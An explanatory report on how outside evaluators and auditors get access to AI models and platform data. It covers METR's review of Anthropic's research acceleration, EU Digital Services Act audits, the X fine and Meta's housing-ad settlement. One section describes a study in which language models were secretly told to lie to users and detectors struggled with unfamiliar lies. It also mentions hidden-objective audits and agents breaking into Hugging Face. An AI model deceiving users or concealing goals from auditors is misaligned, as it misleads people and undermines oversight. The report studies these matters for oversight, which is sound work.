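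An evaluator can have one of these levels of access without another. For example, it can read a company's internal records without using the model they describe, or test an unreleased model without learning how the company made it. In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR use their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

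Companies have reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that even an ordinary API can help outsiders copy a model or extract its training data. But they cite an exercise in which researchers tried to find a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team with only an API did not. Because the successful team had both, the exercise does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

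### Trading access for data

In their simulated audits, which used small neural networks as auditors, Goyal and colleagues also studied the extent to which additional data or computing power could make up for limited access. If two combinations of access, data and computing power work equally well, an auditor and a company can negotiate over which one to use.

In the fairness test, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap between two groups by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the auditing network was reasonably large. More access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

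The third test, on catching lies, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told a model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows roughly how often it rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. Chance would be 50%.

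| Access | 100 example transcripts | 3,000 example transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 73% | 90% |
| One internal layer | 92% | 98% |

On average, using one internal layer with 100 examples worked slightly better than using 3,000 examples without it. Adding more layers helped almost not at all, and making the detector 25 times larger helped only a little.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, their score averaged 99% on familiar lies and 67% on new ones. On one new kind, in which a model changed its normal answer under pressure, the detectors for two of the models fell to about chance. More training examples usually made this problem slightly worse. An evaluator who tested a detector only on familiar lies could therefore give a company a far too favourable result.

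Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on audits specify access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose. That seems sensible, though we cannot tell from three simulated tasks how much of each a real evaluator needs. Their framework also requires known right answers, and nobody has these for questions such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

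If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could outrun attempts to make it safe. METR took up this possibility in 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. METR used these mostly to analyse data.

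Anthropic gave METR measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The dates when most employees could first use each model were among the most useful records. Brinsa (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026) points out that these dates put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

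Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it could not check their scores itself.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Not every model has taken every test, so the index relies on item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. In a common form of the method,

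expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model 2 points above it should score 88%.

To measure acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. METR's main estimate of this ratio for Anthropic, with October 2025 as the dividing date, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio would be 1.9 if, for example, the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year since.

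The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the slope also depends on how the analyst assumes difficulty is spread across the benchmarks. If the hardest benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than assumed, the newest models have advanced less than their scores suggest. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

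The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper.

Based on this measurement and other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with gradable answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. The estimate may not hold for open-ended work.

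### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people now tried far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

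In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for it to run.

That delay is the basis of an objection in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli uses a model in which

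software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour, including work done by AI. If research computing power also doubled, twice as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

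Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with the results of that purchase too. Tadepalli also argues from the company's incentives, whereas METR saw internal figures on computing power. But METR's 80% was a subjective judgement, and a reader has no good way to choose between the two views.

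### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are.

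| METR's finding | What a reader can do |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Compare the trend with public scores, but not retest the unreleased models |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Try other assumptions, as Tadepalli did, without some of the evidence METR used |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration over the next year | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |
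| Progress is about twice as fast overall | Judge METR's reasoning where it is public and trust METR for the rest |

Epoch AI publishes its own index with a confidence interval for each model, so anyone can fit lines to those scores. This is only a rough check, because few results connect Anthropic's internal scores to the public ones, so the two indexes are hard to compare directly. The unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

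Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help its competitors do the same. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made this argument but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

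### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but wrote that the pace of its research had not yet doubled. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

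Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

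The public learned from METR, an outside evaluator, that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its published one. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the comparison, which counts in the company's favour. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares and may not have minded investors hearing that its products were improving twice as fast.

METR had been more critical of the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR had not examined whether Anthropic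 was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the report.

### Terms for evaluators

Anthropic's contract terms have varied. For a smaller review in October 2026, based only on the company's internal risk report, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led only to small changes and a better method in places, without changing their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. In November, Anthropic's stated power covered only non-public information, yet it redacted much more than in October. METR had seen far more sensitive material by then, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much freedom a contract gives the evaluator.

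Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic published its conditions for the evaluators it works with in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It asks that they have expertise in testing advanced models and be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

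METR meets the condition on payment more strictly than a paid auditor could, since it is funded by donations and accepts no fees. It is less independent of non-cash support, and discloses that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing them would not bankrupt METR, but could make its work slower and more expensive. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its assessments.

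Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules help companies trust evaluators, but they also limit who can check the work. Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment of Anthropic, even though colleagues wrote it.

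In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its scientific reasoning and notice if a company had hired someone too friendly. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though it did not publish its prompts or code. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of the standard because METR did not control what it could publish.

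*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the lower end. METR examined the company's records in depth over 11 weeks, but it depended on Anthropic to supply them honestly and could not run the unreleased models to check the scores.

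## Audits and data access required by law or by a court

Anthropic invited METR to review its records and could decline any request. A firm has less choice when a law or court order requires the audit. Lawmakers or a court then control some parts of the audit, most often the question it examines, and the firm can no longer suppress the result. But the firm usually still holds the raw data and often pays the auditor.

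The table compares four such arrangements. The first two come from the EU's Digital Services Act, the third from a US court case against Meta and the fourth from a New York City law on hiring software.

| Point of control | Yearly audit (Article 37) | Vetted researchers (Article 40) | Meta's court settlement | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Set by the Act | Researcher, within the Act's list of risks | Set by the settlement | Set by the city |
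| Sample | Auditor, from the platform's records | Researcher specifies, platform extracts | Housing ads with at least 300 views, as reported by Meta | Usually past applicants |
| Computation | Auditor, partly relying on the platform's tests | Researcher | Meta, with the reviewer repeating the last steps | Auditor |
| Raw data | Platform | Platform, with access for the researcher | Meta | Employer or vendor |
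| Payment | Platform | University or research funder | Meta | Employer or vendor |
| Publication | Platform must publish, minus confidential parts | Researcher must publish free of charge | Justice Department posts the reports | Employer posts a summary |

### The yearly audit under Article 37

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every very large platform to hire an outside auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the risks it creates for society. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer questions and not interfere with the audit.

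The platform chooses the auditor, subject to rules on independence. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. In particular:

- It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It cannot audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
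- Its fee cannot depend on the result.

These rules prevent a platform from openly paying for a good result. They do less to prevent audit capture, because an auditor may still hope to keep the client for the rest of the ten years. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, write that policymakers have overlooked alternatives such as rotating audit firms or setting up a state-funded auditing body.

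The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then has a month to say how it will make them or to justify doing something else. The platform sends the report to the authorities and later publishes it. The European Commission can use a negative opinion as a reason to investigate, but the opinion does not trigger a fine.

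### What the first auditors did

The first reports came out in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors checked compliance with rules on recommendation transparency, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data to target ads. They found that the auditors tested compliance with the same rules in different ways, often without much technical depth, and reached inconsistent results.

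The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. They could inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit an accounts department, where a payment check that works today will probably work tomorrow. Auditors can learn less from a one-day demonstration of a recommendation system, because it responds to each user and changes constantly.

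The rules also leave auditors a lot of discretion. The Commission's regulation on these audits requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but does not specify how much is enough. The Act requires platforms to explain their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language" without defining the phrase. Some leeway is unavoidable, because a test designed for a video feed may not work for an online shop. However, this leeway makes different auditors' verdicts hard to compare.

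An auditor who checks only that an explanation exists may also miss that it is false. Solarova and colleagues cite research using test accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok still explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would standardise algorithmic audits and dilute the more ambitious methods researchers had developed.

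Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. They work at KInIT, which develops such methods, so they have a stake in the recommendation, but their institute has also shown that the approach can work. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, KInIT researchers created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each pair simulating a minor and an adult with the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 recommended videos and checked whether the advertising matched each user's interests.

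The ads that companies bought through TikTok's advertising system showed no sign of targeting minors' interests, which the Act prohibits. But the Act's definition of an advertisement leaves out influencers' paid promotions and brands' posts about their own products. These posts closely matched the minors' interests, and the match was five to eight times as strong as for formal ads shown to adults. Three pairs of accounts are too few to estimate the size of the problem across TikTok.

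An Article 37 auditor who ran the same test would still have to conclude that TikTok had obeyed this rule. When the law sets the question, neither the platform nor the auditor can narrow or widen it, though researchers who use Article 40 have more freedom.

### How researchers get non-public data under Article 40

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first, in force since 2023, covers public data, which researchers mostly get through the platforms' research APIs. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for non-public data through a national regulator.

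The second route could supply much of what the APIs lack. The Commission's detailed rules, adopted in July 2025, give examples of data that researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, advertising prices and the results of platforms' tests of new features. A political scientist could therefore ask who saw each party's posts, instead of guessing from view counts.

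The process has five main steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, describing the project, the data it needs, its funding and how the team will protect the data.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether the researcher qualifies. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment.
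3. If the regulator approves, normally within 80 working days, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data, the deadline and the means of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. The platform supplies the data, and the researcher does the analysis and publishes the results free of charge.

To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. The organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission recognised by a state. No company with a decisive influence over the organisation may get preferential access to the results. The applicant must also be able to keep the data secure. The application must show that the request is proportionate and will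 help people understand risks to society in the EU or assess the platform's efforts to reduce them.

Disclosing a source of funding does not make a researcher independent of it, so regulators still have to judge cases such as a professor with a grant from a platform's competitor. Unlike in Meta's election study, a public authority makes this judgement. Michael Wagner, who observed that study, had called for regulation for much the same reason.

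A platform can ask the regulator to change a request on only two grounds. One is that it does not have the data. The other is that giving access would cause significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also suggest another way to meet the researcher's needs.

A platform cannot refuse a data request on the grounds that the results may be embarrassing, but it may be tempted to call a great deal of data a trade secret. If a researcher asks for the relevance scores of job ads, for example, the platform might argue that individual scores would reveal how its model works and offer averages by age group instead. Averages would be enough to find a gap between age groups, but not to check whether the platform had left some users out. The regulator would need enough technical knowledge to recognize that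 limitation.

Even a successful applicant depends on the platform to extract the right records. Article 40 gives access to data but does not oblige a platform to run a new experiment, so an outsider who wants to change the feeds of a random group of users still needs the company's consent. Terzis and colleagues note that it is unclear how far access extends to the infrastructure that runs the algorithms. Without such access, an auditor may be able to study old relevance scores but not use the model to generate new ones.

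### Early obstacles

Pierri and colleagues took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators. They expected the first decisions on non-public data in late February 2026, about 80 working days after applications opened. They also expected delays, because regulators and university data protection officers tend to worry about legal liability and may impose restrictions the law does not require.

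The new rules require platforms to publish an overview of their data, which should help applicants decide what to request if it is detailed enough. Pierri and colleagues wrote before the first decisions, so they explain why applications might stall but could not report how many applications regulators have since approved, delayed or refused.

There is better evidence about the older route, for public data, because the Commission investigated how X had handled it.

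### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Chan, in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, describes this as the Commission's first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive.

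The Commission's reasoning became public earlier than planned, in January 2026, when Republicans on a US congressional committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision and called it evidence of censorship. Marsh and Seiling point out that this part of the decision concerns posts anyone can see, and that X already sold the same access for at least $5,000 a month.

For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not approve any. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It also asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

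The Commission rejected several of X's reasons for refusing access:

| X's position | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants can pay for the commercial API | Charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts their work |
| Researchers must belong to an institution | Only the route to non-public data requires this |
| Researchers must be based in the EU | The research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere |
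| Research must concern X's design, not how people use it | Studies of content and use also count |
| The terms of service can forbid scraping | Qualified researchers may scrape public pages |

The last answer matters most for checking a platform's honesty, because an auditor who can legally scrape public pages can compare them with the data the research API returns, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission also argued that researchers need not ask for permission first, since waiting for it could cause the kind of delay the Act forbids. But X could still block a scraper until the researcher proved they qualified.

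Other platforms may have to change their rules too. Meta and TikTok limit their research tools to people from certain kinds of organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that researchers don't need an affiliation to access public data. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that both companies had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data.

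Neither Marsh nor Seiling is neutral about the decision. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that supports applicants. But their figures come from the Commission, which drew on X's internal documents and on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. The Commission did not accept every complaint against X, and found no breach in how long X let researchers keep their access.

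X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up a plan to improve researchers' access. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an action plan from X in July, but approval does not mean that researchers have received data.

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the whole decision, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support them (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission told reporters that it had a solid case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If the court sides with X, platforms could return to some of the restrictions that the Commission rejected.

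The fine came more than two years after the duty to share public data began, too late to help researchers who wanted to study the European elections of June 2024. Fines may change how platforms treat later applicants, but they do not recover data lost in the meantime.

### Meta's settlement over housing ads

After a U.S. court case, Meta instead had to change its algorithm and regularly prove that the change was working. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, in part by using algorithms that relied on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same month. The penalty was $115,054, the maximum under that law, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

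The more important part of the settlement was a promise to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system and its targets work.

The eligible audience consists of users who match the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions, or views, that this audience received in that time. Its delivered share is its share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. Then:

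variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose women make up 55% of the eligible audience and men 45%, but 70% of the ad's impressions go to women and 30% to men. The variance is ½ × (15% + 15%), or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

The VRS does this by changing bids in the ad auction. Meta ranks competing ads by a total value:

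total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

While an ad is running, the VRS measures its variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the earlier example, an ad with a $1 bid and a 4% chance of a click from Maria was worth 4 cents and lost to one worth 5 cents. If the losing ad were for housing and women were seeing too little of it, a multiplier of 1.3 would raise its value to 5.2 cents and it would win. The system uses a numerical summary of each viewer to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It does not receive Maria's sex or race directly.

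The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the final targets and Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Maximum variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
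|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, and the Justice Department had to consent. Every four months, Guidehouse checked whether Meta had met the targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that Meta had to provide any information necessary for this check, and that the court would settle disputes about what to provide.

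Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly, because it did not have records of individual users or impressions.

Guidehouse, the reviewer, repeated Meta's calculation and also tested earlier steps with invented data, so Imana and colleagues are a little unfair to describe it as simply repeating the calculation. Meta does not record users' race and estimates it from surname and area, so Guidehouse created 10 million combinations of the two. Meta ran these through its system, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations.

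One of these tests examined the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that the average variance was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it. The noise reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, so in this test it made Meta look worse. The figure for a single ad could be almost meaningless, because the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across 30 runs on identical data.

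Guidehouse also found gaps in the real data for the 2024 review period. Some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and for 1.67% of ads the number of impressions differed by more than 20% depending on whether Meta had counted by sex or by race. Guidehouse recalculated the results as if every affected ad had failed. The biggest drop was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

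Guidehouse carefully checked whether Meta had met the targets, as far as anyone could tell from Meta's totals. Nobody asked it to assess whether the targets were good, or whether people saw more housing ads as a result.

### What outsiders found

Imana and colleagues took up those questions without Meta's help, and found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms.

The settlement counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero.

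The compliance test also gives every ad equal weight. Up to 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, so Meta could in theory let the ads with the most impressions be the ones that fail. The researchers had no comparable data on housing ads, so they estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads. The 19% with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of the total. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, and the reviewer could easily check by comparing impressions for the ads that pass and fail.

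Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other group. The ad might then reach fewer people in both groups.

The researchers then tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran ads in identical pairs, except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for things other than housing, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list people's race and gender. Six ads, each tested three times for each of two characteristics, gave 36 pairs.

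Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was usually below 5% even without the VRS.

This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses. They estimated them by averaging the delivery of their own ads with the VRS switched on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test shows that the VRS drew very different ads towards a similar audience, as it should, but only Meta's data could show whether that audience was the right one.

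The finding on cost does not depend on that estimate. With the VRS on, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The hair-product ad normally reached more Black people and more women, but in four of its six tests with the VRS on, both groups in the comparison saw less of it. The two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the differences between individual pairs, but it is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across 36 pairs.

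Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did, for the same money. Most advertisers could not do this because they do not know their audience's race, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement's targets do not apply. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The researchers ran this comparison three times but with only one ad, so the result is tentative and needs further investigation. It suggests that Meta applied the system more strictly to ads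 under court oversight.

Guidehouse could examine every housing ad that Meta reported, but it had no cost figures and ran no ads of its own. The researchers could measure cost and reach, but only for their own small ads. Imana and colleagues recommend that future reviewers get access to internal data and tools for running experiments. The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026.

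### New York City's Local Law 144

The duty to audit was clear for Meta, which a court order named, and for the platforms that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act. It is less clear under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach.

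The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that uses pymetrics' recommendations could decide that its recruiters give more weight to CVs, and that it therefore needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the recruiters do give CVs more weight.

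Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found bias audits on only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt or might have ignored the requirement.

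## Can an auditor who depends on the platform be impartial?

Under New York's hiring law, an auditor can count as independent even if the employer or vendor chooses and pays it. Critics doubt that such an auditor can be impartial, and they have similar doubts about unpaid researchers who need a platform's data. They argue that money and the hope of future access bias auditors, and that firms narrow the question and pick friendly researchers. They also fear that a cooperative audit gives a firm undeserved credit and draws attention away from adversarial work. Defenders of cooperation answer that outsiders cannot measure some harms without the firm's help, and that adversarial audits also have errors and biases.

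### What auditors agree on

*Who Audits the Auditors?* reports on a survey sent to 189 organisations connected with algorithm audits. Of the 152 people who replied, only 56 had worked on an audit. The others included academics, campaigners and a few regulators. Nearly all respondents (99%) thought that rules on audits were missing or too weak, but they disagreed about what the rules should say.

| Proposal | Support | How respondents divided |
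|---|---|---|
| Require audits by law | 95% | 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems |
| Require firms to disclose results | 82% | 42% wanted the full code, methods and results, 39% only key figures |
| Define in law what an audit involves | 47% | The other 53% preferred general standards |

The respondents also differed over what counts as evidence. Overall, 74% rejected the idea that a bias audit can examine outcomes without the code and methods behind them. Only 33% of first-party auditors, who have the most access, and 38% of third-party auditors, who have the least, rejected it. Each of these groups had about a dozen members, so their difference from the overall figure may be due to chance.

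Auditors supported disclosure more often than they practised it. Of the 43 asked in the survey for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said client agreements prevented them from sharing more. Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy audited HireVue, told the researchers she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

The survey covered what auditors wanted and the obstacles they faced, but it did not assess whether their verdicts were fair. Most respondents worked in the United States, and people unhappy with the state of auditing may have been more likely to reply.

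### Payment and the hope of more work

O'Neil's remark illustrates the simplest argument against paid auditors, which is that they need clients and clients prefer lenient auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence of this from older kinds of auditing, including research on car-emissions tests in the United States. Drivers tended not to return to a station that had failed their car, and stations with more services to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. Familiarity may have a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

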